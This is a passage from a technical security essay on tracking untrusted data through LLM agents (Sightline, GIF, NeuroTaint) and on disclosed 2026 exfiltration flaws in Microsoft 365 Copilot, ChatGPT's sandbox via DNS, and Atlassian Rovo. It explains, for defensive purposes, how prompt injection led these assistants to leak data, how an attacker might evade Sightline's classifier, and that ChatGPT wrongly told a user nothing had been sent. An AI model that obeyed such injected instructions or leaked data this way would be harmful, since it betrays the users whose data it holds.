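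$$m_t(S) = \sum_{i \in S} a_{ti}$$

Here $a_{ti}$ is the weight that the head gives to token $i$. Every other operation in a transformer works on one token at a time, so attention is the only route from an input to the answer. Xu and colleagues prove that a small change to an input does not affect the answer if no such route connects them.

However, a high attention weight does not prove that the model used an input. For example, a head may attend to a row of dashes separating two parts of a prompt, even though the dashes do not affect the answer. Sightline therefore records each head separately and learns from labelled examples which attention patterns indicate use.

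For each head, it records the average attention weight on the input, the highest weight, and the input's share of the attention given to the prompt. Qwen3-8B, an open model with 1,152 heads, therefore produces 3,456 numbers for each input. A logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, turns these numbers into one score. Averaging the heads in each layer instead lowered accuracy by about 7 to 14 points on the four models tested.

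### Why gradients and removal can mislead

A gradient measures how much an output changes when an input changes very slightly. In *GIF*, Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) use gradients to put an upper limit on how much information flows from part of a prompt to the output. In their example, a job applicant's CV contains a hidden instruction to recommend the applicant. They estimate that 82 bits flow from this instruction into the recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's criteria.

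Their proof covers small changes around one particular prompt, and such changes reveal little when the model is confident. If $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote, Xu and colleagues show that:

$$\lVert \nabla_u \log p \rVert \le \sqrt{2}\,(1-p)\,\lVert J \rVert$$

Here $u$ is the input in numerical form, and $J$ describes how strongly the input affects the model's raw score for each possible token. As $p$ approaches 1, the gradient approaches zero unless $J$ grows enough to offset this.

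Suppose the workplace assistant reads a complaint and answers "refund" with 99.9% confidence. Slightly altering the complaint would barely change that confidence, so the gradient is tiny. But the answer still depends on the complaint, because a different one might have led to "no refund". Such high confidence is common. In about one in five of Qwen3-8B's outputs, all other tokens together had less than 1% of the probability.

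Another approach is to remove an input and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. This works for the confident refund but can fail when the same text appears twice. If an order number is in both the subject and the body of an email, removing one copy may not make the answer less likely, because the model can use the other.

Xu and colleagues tested both weaknesses using AUROC, which measures how well a method ranks inputs that reached the answer above inputs that did not. A score of 50 is no better than chance, and 100 is perfect. When they added two extra copies of an input, the removal method's score fell from at least 92.9 to between 54.0 and 68.8, while Sightline scored at least 99.0. On the most confident fifth of outputs, their stronger version of GIF scored 62.5 to 75.3, and Sightline scored 90.9 to 96.0.

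Štorek and colleagues report near-perfect recall for GIF on their own tests, which include AgentDojo. When Xu and colleagues set GIF to miss only about 1% of true dependencies, it removed at most 12.1% of the unnecessary ones. The two results are compatible because any method can avoid misses by keeping nearly every label.

### Setting the miss rate

Sightline also needs a threshold score below which it drops an input's label. Xu and colleagues choose it by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past scores to limit future errors:

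1. Collect $n$ groups of labelled calls. In their tests, a group is a code repository together with its forks.
2. From each group, randomly pick one input that did reach the answer, and record its score.
3. Choose the acceptable miss rate $\alpha$ and calculate $k = \lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor$.
4. Use the $k$-th lowest score as the threshold.

With 1,000 groups and a target of 1%, $k$ is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-lowest score. If a new group resembles the old ones, the score of an input picked from it in the same way is equally likely to fall at any place in the ranking, so the chance that it is below the threshold is at most 10 in 1,001.

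The test used calls from 2,103 repository families that were not in Sightline's training data. Between 12% and 14% of the inputs did not reach the output. The table shows the share of these inputs that each method identified when set to miss about 1% of true dependencies.

| Model | Sightline | Best other method | Sightline, threshold from another collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6% | 29.4% | 56.2% |
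| Granite 4.2 3B | 58.5% | 22.4% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 61.6% | 37.7% | 60.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 43.9% | 26.8% | 43.8% |

Nemotron is a hybrid that passes most information between tokens by another mechanism, which may explain its lower score.

These are strong results, but only about an eighth of the inputs had unnecessary labels to begin with, so Sightline would drop roughly 5 to 9% of all labels in such programs. Dropping one label may also have no effect. If a prompt contains two untrusted emails, the answer remains untrusted until Sightline drops the labels on both.

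The reference answers are also uncertain, because the researchers produced them much as they had for PRISM, with invented input values and a majority vote among three models, which could recognise only visible influence. As a separate check, the researchers planted unique names, numbers and addresses in prompts, and Sightline detected all 476 cases in which the output repeated one.

A company that rents its model from a provider usually can't see the attention weights. Sightline can instead run the recorded prompt and answer through an open model. Across 12 pairings of the four test models, this changed accuracy by −4.2 to +3.2 points. All four models are small, so the result is weak evidence about the largest commercial ones.

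### Sightline in an agent

Xu and colleagues also replayed tool calls that a Qwen3-8B agent had made on AgentDojo under attack. They compared the methods on 120 turns, this time allowing them to miss up to 5% of true dependencies. Sightline removed 50.0% of the label creep and missed 3.9% of true dependencies. The next best method removed 38.3% of the label creep, and the other six removed at most 15.7%.

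A policy like FIDES's blocks any consequential call with an untrusted label. Using Sightline's labels, such a policy blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack. Using labels from three of the other methods, it let through up to one of these calls on average in at least one version of the test. But 34 calls are too few to rule out a failure rate of several per cent.

The experiment does not show how many more tasks the agent could complete. The researchers counted removed labels, not legitimate calls the policy would newly allow, and a replay cannot show what the agent would have done next.

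### Could an attacker break the guarantee?

The limit on misses assumes that new calls are *exchangeable* with the calibration calls, meaning that shuffling the two groups together would not change the probabilities. Ordinary differences between programs seem manageable, since Sightline's miss rate stayed near 1% when the threshold came from another collection. Attackers are harder to handle because they choose their text after the company sets the threshold.

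The limit also applies only to the average miss rate. A 1% miss rate could mean that Sightline misses one dependency in a hundred everywhere, or that it nearly always fails on a few kinds of prompt. An attacker who found one of those prompts could use it repeatedly. Misses do cluster to some extent. With a 5% limit on Qwen3-8B, Sightline missed 10.1% in the most confident fifth of outputs. Setting a separate threshold for each fifth kept the miss rate in every fifth within a 1% target, though somewhat fewer labels were removed.

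Attackers could also try to write text that influences the model while receiving a low score. Xu and colleagues prove that a head can give an input almost no weight even when changing that input would reverse the output. This seems unlikely to happen by accident, since in their Qwen3-8B data each of the 11,746 inputs that reached the answer got a weight of 1% or more from at least 11 heads.

An attacker may find it easier to fool the classifier than to avoid the model's attention. Attention from some heads lowers an input's score, so an attacker could word the text to attract it. The researchers plan to release the trained classifiers, and anyone can run the open models, so an attacker could test many wordings in private. The wording would also have to make the agent obey, and nobody has shown how hard it is to do both. The AgentDojo attacks did not target Sightline, so the 34 blocked calls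 are weak evidence about this risk.

### NeuroTaint's search after the run

An investigator can look for dependencies after an agent has finished. Cai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe NeuroTaint, which reconstructs paths from sources to sinks using the agent's logs. It works in three stages:

1. It builds a graph of tool calls and memory operations and marks data from declared sources. It saves these marks with stored notes, so a note that the agent reads days later still has its origin attached.
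2. When the agent uses a declared sink, NeuroTaint compares the call with each source that could have reached it. It looks for a unique marker that it added to the source, then for shared wording, then for similar meaning.
3. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the same call if the source had contained neutral text.

The last stage can detect a web page that changes which tool the agent uses, even if none of the page's words appear in the call. But it replaces one source at a time, so it shares a weakness with removal. If two pages give the same instruction, the model may correctly predict that the agent would have made the call with only one of them present.

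Cai and colleagues built TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, to test NeuroTaint. In half of the scenarios, data from a source influences a sink.

| Method | Paths found, of 200 | False alarms, of 200 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroTaint | 187 | 16 | 92.1% | 93.5% |
| FIDES, used as a detector | 108 | 106 | 50.5% | 54.0% |

The comparison puts FIDES at a disadvantage because FIDES is designed to block forbidden flows, not to find the source of each action. The version tested raised no alarms in four frameworks, possibly because of how the researchers connected it. It also lost its labels between sessions, although the published design labels stored data. The methods scored almost the same on two existing benchmarks of unsafe actions.

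NeuroTaint wrongly flagged all 14 scenarios in which the source and the sink merely concerned the same topic, but only one of 140 ordinary scenarios without a real path. At the hypothetical company, many emails, tickets and reports discuss the same projects, so false alarms could be much more common than on TaintBench.

The audit took 0.25 seconds on average for each run of a full or partial scenario and did not slow the agent. Wang and colleagues list the NeuroTaint paper as not yet peer reviewed and advise more caution about conclusions in this area than about research on citing sources.

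### What a missed dependency costs

The consequences of a miss depend on the method and the sink. The table compares a plain text reply to Dana with an automatic refund.

| Method | Plain text reply | Automatic refund |
|---|---|---|
| Combine all labels | No miss, but perhaps a needless warning | No miss, but perhaps a needless approval |
| Hide inputs, then generate | The reply omits something | The amount may be wrong, but hidden text cannot have dictated it |
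| Drop labels after generation, as Sightline does | Untrusted text appears without a warning | A stranger's email can trigger the refund |
| Audit the logs, as NeuroTaint does | An investigator overlooks a source | The money has gone, and the cause stays hidden |

Sightline's 1% miss rate can make a dropped label seem more reliable than it is. Suppose 870 of a program's 1,000 inputs reach the output and 130 do not. At that miss rate, Sightline wrongly drops about 9 of the 870 labels. It correctly drops 44 to 66% of the other 130, or about 57 to 85. Roughly one dropped label in ten would therefore belong to an input that the output had used.

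For a plain text reply, that error rate may be acceptable in exchange for fewer warnings. For refunds, the company would do better to combine all the labels and ask a person to approve the doubtful cases. If that produced too many approval requests, the company could hide the untrusted inputs and generate the call again, which would keep the label accurate.

A stricter limit on Sightline's misses at dangerous sinks would require much more data. The threshold formula requires $k$ to be at least 1, so a target of one miss in a thousand requires at least 999 groups of labelled calls. With fewer, Sightline could not drop any labels. Even with enough data, the target would apply only to inputs that resemble the calibration set, and a stranger who wants a refund has an incentive to write one that doesn't.

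## Why inventories miss sinks as products change

A label check protects only the sinks where a team has installed it, so the team still needs a list of sinks even if every label is right. The workplace assistant's inventory lists twelve flows and describes the product as it was when the team traced them, but other teams will keep adding clients, integrations and scripts.

People who work on these systems disagree about whether an inventory of sinks can stay complete. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) argues that attackers who find one output path blocked will look for another trusted one, such as a link preview or a log. Jedrzejewski and colleagues are more hopeful because they expect a tool to regenerate the threat model each time a developer adds a component.

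Flaws that researchers disclosed in three large products in 2026 help test these views. Each vendor had put controls on the obvious sinks, but data left through one that the controls didn't cover.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot: a control that ran too late

SearchLeak affected the enterprise search feature of Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches an employee's email, calendar and files. A link to this feature could include a search query, which Copilot treated as instructions. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a link to a genuine Microsoft address, and the attack began when an employee clicked it.

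Microsoft had anticipated that the model might write dangerous HTML. Copilot wrapped each finished answer in a code block, which makes a browser display HTML as text. The page's CSP also limited which hosts could supply images. Taler describes how an image request got past both controls:

1. The model starts its answer, and the browser receives the text in pieces as the model writes it (streaming).
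2. The answer includes an image whose address contains data from the employee's mailbox.
3. The browser displays the unfinished answer as HTML and requests the image from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which the CSP permits.
4. Bing's image search fetches a picture from a second address inside the request. That address belongs to the attacker, whose server receives the data.
5. Copilot finishes the answer and wraps it in a code block, after the data has gone.

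A control that waits for the finished answer can protect someone who opens the conversation later, but the browser acts on the first pieces as they arrive. Taler recommends making the text safe when it is displayed, but a filter that searches each piece for an image tag can miss a tag split across two pieces. Encoding avoids this problem by replacing each angle bracket with a code that the browser shows as an ordinary character, so it works on any piece without having to recognise a tag.

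The CSP failed much as it had in EchoLeak, where a permitted Teams service forwarded the request. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025, and SearchLeak affected the same family of products a year later through a different permitted host. Taler does not say whether Microsoft had reviewed the other hosts in between. Such a review would be a large job because the policy permitted every address ending in bing.com, and the reviewer would have to know what each service there does with a request.

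A good inventory would probably have included this sink, because a browser that loads images is the best-known example. The row would have listed two existing controls, and a reader might have concluded that they were enough. The row would have exposed the flaw only if it also recorded when each control takes effect and what the permitted hosts do with a request.

Varonis points out that Copilot itself could not reach the internet in this attack. A team that examined only the assistant's own connections would have found no way for data to leave.

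Microsoft rated the flaw critical and has fixed it. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* records no reports of active exploitation. Taler gives no success rate, so it is unclear how reliably the attack worked.

### ChatGPT: lookups from a closed environment

ChatGPT can write Python programs and run them in an isolated Linux environment, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. OpenAI says this environment cannot make direct network requests, and Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) found that ordinary attempts to contact an outside host failed.

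OpenAI had also restricted the more obvious routes for data to leave. The web search tool would not send sensitive parts of a conversation in a query. Customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, can send data to outside services, but only after the user sees the data and its destination and approves the transfer.

The isolated environment could still look up hostnames. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address that computers use to connect. A lookup works as follows:

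1. A program asks a server called a resolver for the address that belongs to a hostname.
2. If the resolver doesn't already know the answer, it passes the hostname along until the question reaches the server responsible for that domain.
3. Whoever controls that server can read the hostname.
4. The server's answer returns to the program through the resolver.

A program can send a message by looking up a hostname that contains it, without connecting to the attacker's server. The answers to these lookups can carry messages back. Check Point Research used this two-way channel to run commands inside the environment, bypassing the checks on ChatGPT's ordinary responses.

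In one demonstration, a GPT acting as a personal doctor read a patient's lab results. The patient's name and the GPT's medical assessment reached the researchers' server, and the user saw no request for approval. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it hadn't. According to the researchers, the model did not treat the lookups as an external transfer because it operated as if the environment could not send data out.

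The Varonis researchers asked Rovo, Atlassian's assistant, what it could read, and got a long list that helped them plan their attack. But an assistant asked to list its own sinks is likely to omit some, because its description of the product depends on what its developers have told it, and they are unlikely to have mentioned the resolver.

OpenAI told Check Point that it had already identified the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence of malicious use. Check Point does not describe the fix. To prevent the problem, the resolver could answer only for approved names and refuse the others without forwarding them.

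Sending data through DNS is an old technique that ordinary network security guidance covers. It is harder to recognise that a resolver reads the model's output, because developers usually think of the resolver as part of the network.

### Atlassian Rovo: a switch for searching

Rovo works across Atlassian's workplace products, including Jira for tracking tasks and Confluence for storing documents. Administrators can turn off its web search for a whole organisation. When Atlassian announced web search for custom agents, it suggested turning the feature on for a market research agent and leaving it off for an agent that answers questions about internal policy. A customer could reasonably have understood the setting as controlling whether an agent goes online.

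PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack that worked with web search off. A user uploads a document containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, as the user intended. The hidden instructions then make Rovo add the results to the attacker's web address and open the resulting URL. Rovo doesn't ask for approval, and a user who returns to the chat later sees only suggested changes to the tickets.

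The setting turned off web search but left the separate tool for opening web pages available. That tool would also open addresses that Rovo had written itself, a behavior OpenAI and Anthropic had already restricted in their own products.

Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo* describes two switches, one for searching the web and one for accessing public web pages. To keep Rovo off the web, an administrator would presumably need to turn off the access switch. PromptArmor describes testing only the search setting, so it is unclear whether the access switch would have stopped the attack or even existed at the time. Atlassian also warns that a connected tool may still work with web access off, because connected apps have their own settings.

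Blocking Rovo in one product can leave a similar gap. If a company runs several Jira apps on one site and blocks Rovo in one, the shared search and chat stay available as long as another Jira app has Rovo enabled (The Hacker News, 2026).

The evidence for the web search bypass comes only from PromptArmor, which sells AI security services. PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click", but The Hacker News objects that the victim still has to give Rovo the document and make a request. The objection is fair, although the victim never chooses to send data to anyone outside their own company.

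### One flaw in Rovo or two?

Varonis published RovoBlast on 7 August 2026, two days after PromptArmor's report. Both attacks made Rovo send company data to an attacker's server, so a team might assume that one fix stopped both.

| | PromptArmor's attack | RovoBlast |
|---|---|---|
| How the instructions arrive | Hidden in a document or other content | In a link that opens Rovo |
| What the user does | Supplies the content and makes a normal request | Clicks the link |
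| How the data leaves | The tool that opens web pages | A browsing agent, or a request for an image |
| Reported to Atlassian | 23 May 2026 | 4 November 2025 |
| Last reported status | Unfixed on 5 August 2026 | Fixed on 8 July 2026 |

The browsing agent, ResearchAgent, can visit a series of websites without further instructions from the user. The image request comes from the flaw's record on Bugcrowd, a service that handles vulnerability reports and rewards. In that record, *One-Click Data Exfiltration via rovoChatPrompt URL Parameter (Confluence / Rovo)*, loacker explains that Atlassian's fix stopped such links from inserting and running an attacker's prompt.

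This fix closes a source. Neither Varonis nor loacker describes a change to the ways data could leave, and PromptArmor still described Rovo as vulnerable four weeks later. The reports therefore concern two flaws in how instructions get in. Both attacks may have used the same flaw to get data out, since each depended on Rovo requesting an address that contained private data, but the researchers don't establish whether the same code made the requests.

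A sink inventory would make this easier to see if it kept the row for outgoing web requests open until Atlassian restricted those requests. Fixing the link would not close that row. As of 8 August, The Hacker News had found no confirmation that PromptArmor's attack had been fixed.

Atlassian places more of the responsibility on its customers. A spokesperson told SecurityWeek, for its article *Critical One-Click Vulnerability in Atlassian’s Rovo AI Exposed Enterprise Data*, that a user must first give Rovo untrusted content, and advised customers to check that content comes from a trusted source. The company also said it was working on further controls. The advice is hard to follow when a document's instructions are invisible. PromptArmor notes that the instructions could also arrive in a support ticket, and a support team can't accept tickets only from people it trusts.

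### Why teams overlook these flows

The failures have several causes, each of which suggests something for an inventory to record.

| Cause | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Another team or company runs the consumer | The ticketing system emails complaint summaries to customers | Who runs it and what it does with the text |
| A control covers a feature instead of a channel | Rovo can open pages with web search off | Every component that can make the same request |
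| The check comes too late | Copilot's browser loads an image before the answer is complete | When the consumer first reads the text |
| A permitted destination forwards data | Bing fetches an address that the attacker chose | Where each permitted host can send data |
| Infrastructure carries the data | A DNS lookup leaves ChatGPT's isolated environment | Resolvers and other supporting services |

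The other problems are harder to notice when a different team or company owns the component involved. Bing's image search was presumably working as its developers intended when it fetched a picture from another site, so they had no obvious reason to warn the Copilot team. Rovo can connect to more than 50 outside platforms, according to Varonis. Any of those platforms' owners could change how their software handles a link without telling Atlassian.

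The Hamburg study's row for output handling was empty even though the company's diagram already included the flow, so keeping a list of flows up to date would not have filled that gap.

The three 2026 cases suggest that controls can be incomplete, but they are weaker evidence that product changes cause the gaps. None of the researchers traces a flaw to a particular release, so the gaps may have been there from the start. ChatGPT's macOS app is a clearer example of a product change creating a gap, because OpenAI released it without the web version's image check.

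Published cases also overrepresent failure, because researchers seldom hear about a sink that a vendor found and closed before release. They therefore cannot show how often inventories miss sinks.

### Adding link previews to the workplace assistant

Each new feature can create several flows. If an application produces $m$ kinds of output and has $n$ consumers, the number of direct flows is at most $m \times n$. Adding one consumer raises that limit by:

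$$m(n+1) - mn = m$$

Four of the workplace assistant's outputs are replies, outgoing mail, notifications and complaint summaries. Five consumers might read them: the web page, the phone app, the mail programs, the ticketing system and the log viewer. That allows up to 20 direct flows, though many won't exist. For example, a notification has no reason to go to the ticketing system.

The company's web team now builds a link previewer. Before text appears on a screen, the previewer fetches any page the text links to and adds the page's title and picture. Other teams start using it too. This one new consumer can read all four outputs, so the limit rises from 20 to 24.

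| Output | When the previewer fetches the link | Existing check | Why the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | When the reply appears | Page loads images only from approved hosts | The company's server makes the request, so the browser's rule doesn't apply |
| Outgoing mail | When the employee reviews the draft | Employee confirms each message | Data can leave before the employee decides |
| Notification | Before the notification reaches the phone | Length limit | An address containing a secret can be short |
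| Complaint summary | When support staff open the ticket | Form requires certain fields | A permitted text field can contain a link |

After this change, an attacker who could influence any of the four outputs could put private data in a link and receive it without anyone clicking. The web team might reasonably regard this as a change to the display, and the checks in the third column would still work as designed.

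A new flow does not always need a new control. One rule in the previewer, such as fetching pages only from approved company sites, could protect all four outputs. The reviewer should still examine the flows separately, because they start at different times and contain different data. For example, the company might allow previews in replies but not in mail that an employee has yet to confirm.

The calculation also omits text that one consumer passes to another. Among $n$ consumers there can be up to $n(n-1)$ such flows, counting each direction separately. Adding the previewer raises this limit from 20 to 30, although again most of them will not exist. One would exist if the ticketing system included a preview's title in its emails to customers.

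A previewer can also be a source. It brings in titles from strangers' web pages, and the assistant may later read them as part of a ticket or conversation. Lan and colleagues delivered hidden instructions through such previews, so a team that added this feature would need to add the previewer to its diagram as both a source and a sink.

### Ways to keep the inventory current

People who favour inventories can reply that a team doesn't have to start again after every change. When the previewer is added, the team can begin with the four new direct flows and then check whether the previewer passes text anywhere else.

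A company could require this review whenever someone adds a consumer, a kind of output or a permitted host. This depends on people recognising that a change requires a review, and a developer who considers previews a display feature may not report them. Denying access to the assistant's text by default would help, because each request for access would then start a review.

This works for software the company controls, but it would miss changes in Bing or in a customer's mail program. The rule should also cover changes to existing consumers. If the workplace assistant started streaming its answers, the list of consumers would stay the same, but a check on finished answers would no longer protect the browser.

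There is little evidence about how well such reviews work over time. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues studied one version of one company's system, and neither they nor Scandariato and colleagues followed an inventory across releases. The student teams in Scandariato and colleagues' study missed most of the applicable threats in a single analysis, which is a reason to expect modest results even when teams do the review.

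Generating diagrams from code depends less on what developers remember to report. A tool could analyse each release, compare the result with the previous diagram and show reviewers the new arrows. TaintP2X and *ChainFuzzer* can trace real paths in existing programs, but their results don't show how many new sinks such a comparison would catch. Jedrzejewski and colleagues propose automatic updates, which remain untested.

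Code analysis would probably have helped with some of the 2026 flaws more than others. Atlassian could have searched Rovo's code for every function that opens a web address and checked whether the search setting disabled each one. The analysis would have been less useful for ChatGPT's isolated environment, because ChatGPT writes the programs that run there after OpenAI releases the product. A tool would have needed Bing's code as well as Copilot's to find SearchLeak's route.

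Tests with marked data can find a sink that nobody has listed. The team puts an invented secret, such as the name of a nonexistent project, in a test mailbox. It then gives the assistant hostile prompts, opens the replies in real clients and records every outbound connection. If the secret appears in a connection where it doesn't belong, the team can trace the leak to its cause.

A test for SearchLeak would have to record requests while the answer was still streaming and flag the secret even in a request to a permitted host such as Bing. A test for the ChatGPT flaw would have to record DNS lookups. It should also flag any unexpected hostname, because a program can split or encode the secret so that a simple search doesn't find it.

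Customers can't observe all of this themselves. Rovo's requests come from Atlassian's systems, so a monitor on the customer's network might not record them. A customer could still set up a receiving server and check whether the secret arrives, as PromptArmor did when it read Jira tickets in its server's logs.

Lan and colleagues' checks on an agent's output missed nearly all the successful attacks, which is some evidence for watching the network. Varonis recommends periodic tests with planted prompts but does not report how many leaks such tests find. OpenAI had already found the DNS problem itself, which shows that a vendor can find such flaws, but Check Point does not say how OpenAI did it.

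Reading logs after an attack is a poor substitute for these tests. Mascellino (2026), in *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*, notes that the attack left an audit trail resembling ordinary research. An invented secret appearing on an outside server is much easier to interpret than such a trail, because no legitimate activity would send it out of the test system.

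A test that finds nothing is weaker evidence. If a leak occurs in a fraction $p$ of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of missing it in all $k$ runs is:

$$(1-p)^k$$

A leak that occurs in 5% of runs would go unseen about 36% of the time in 20 runs and about 5% of the time in 60 runs. This assumes that the test prompts can reach the sink. If none of them makes the assistant write a link, the previewer will have nothing to fetch, and repeating the test won't reveal the leak.

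The team can reduce this risk by adding test prompts for each consumer in its inventory and for published attacks. It also needs to repeat the tests on a schedule, since a permitted service can start forwarding data even if the assistant has not changed.
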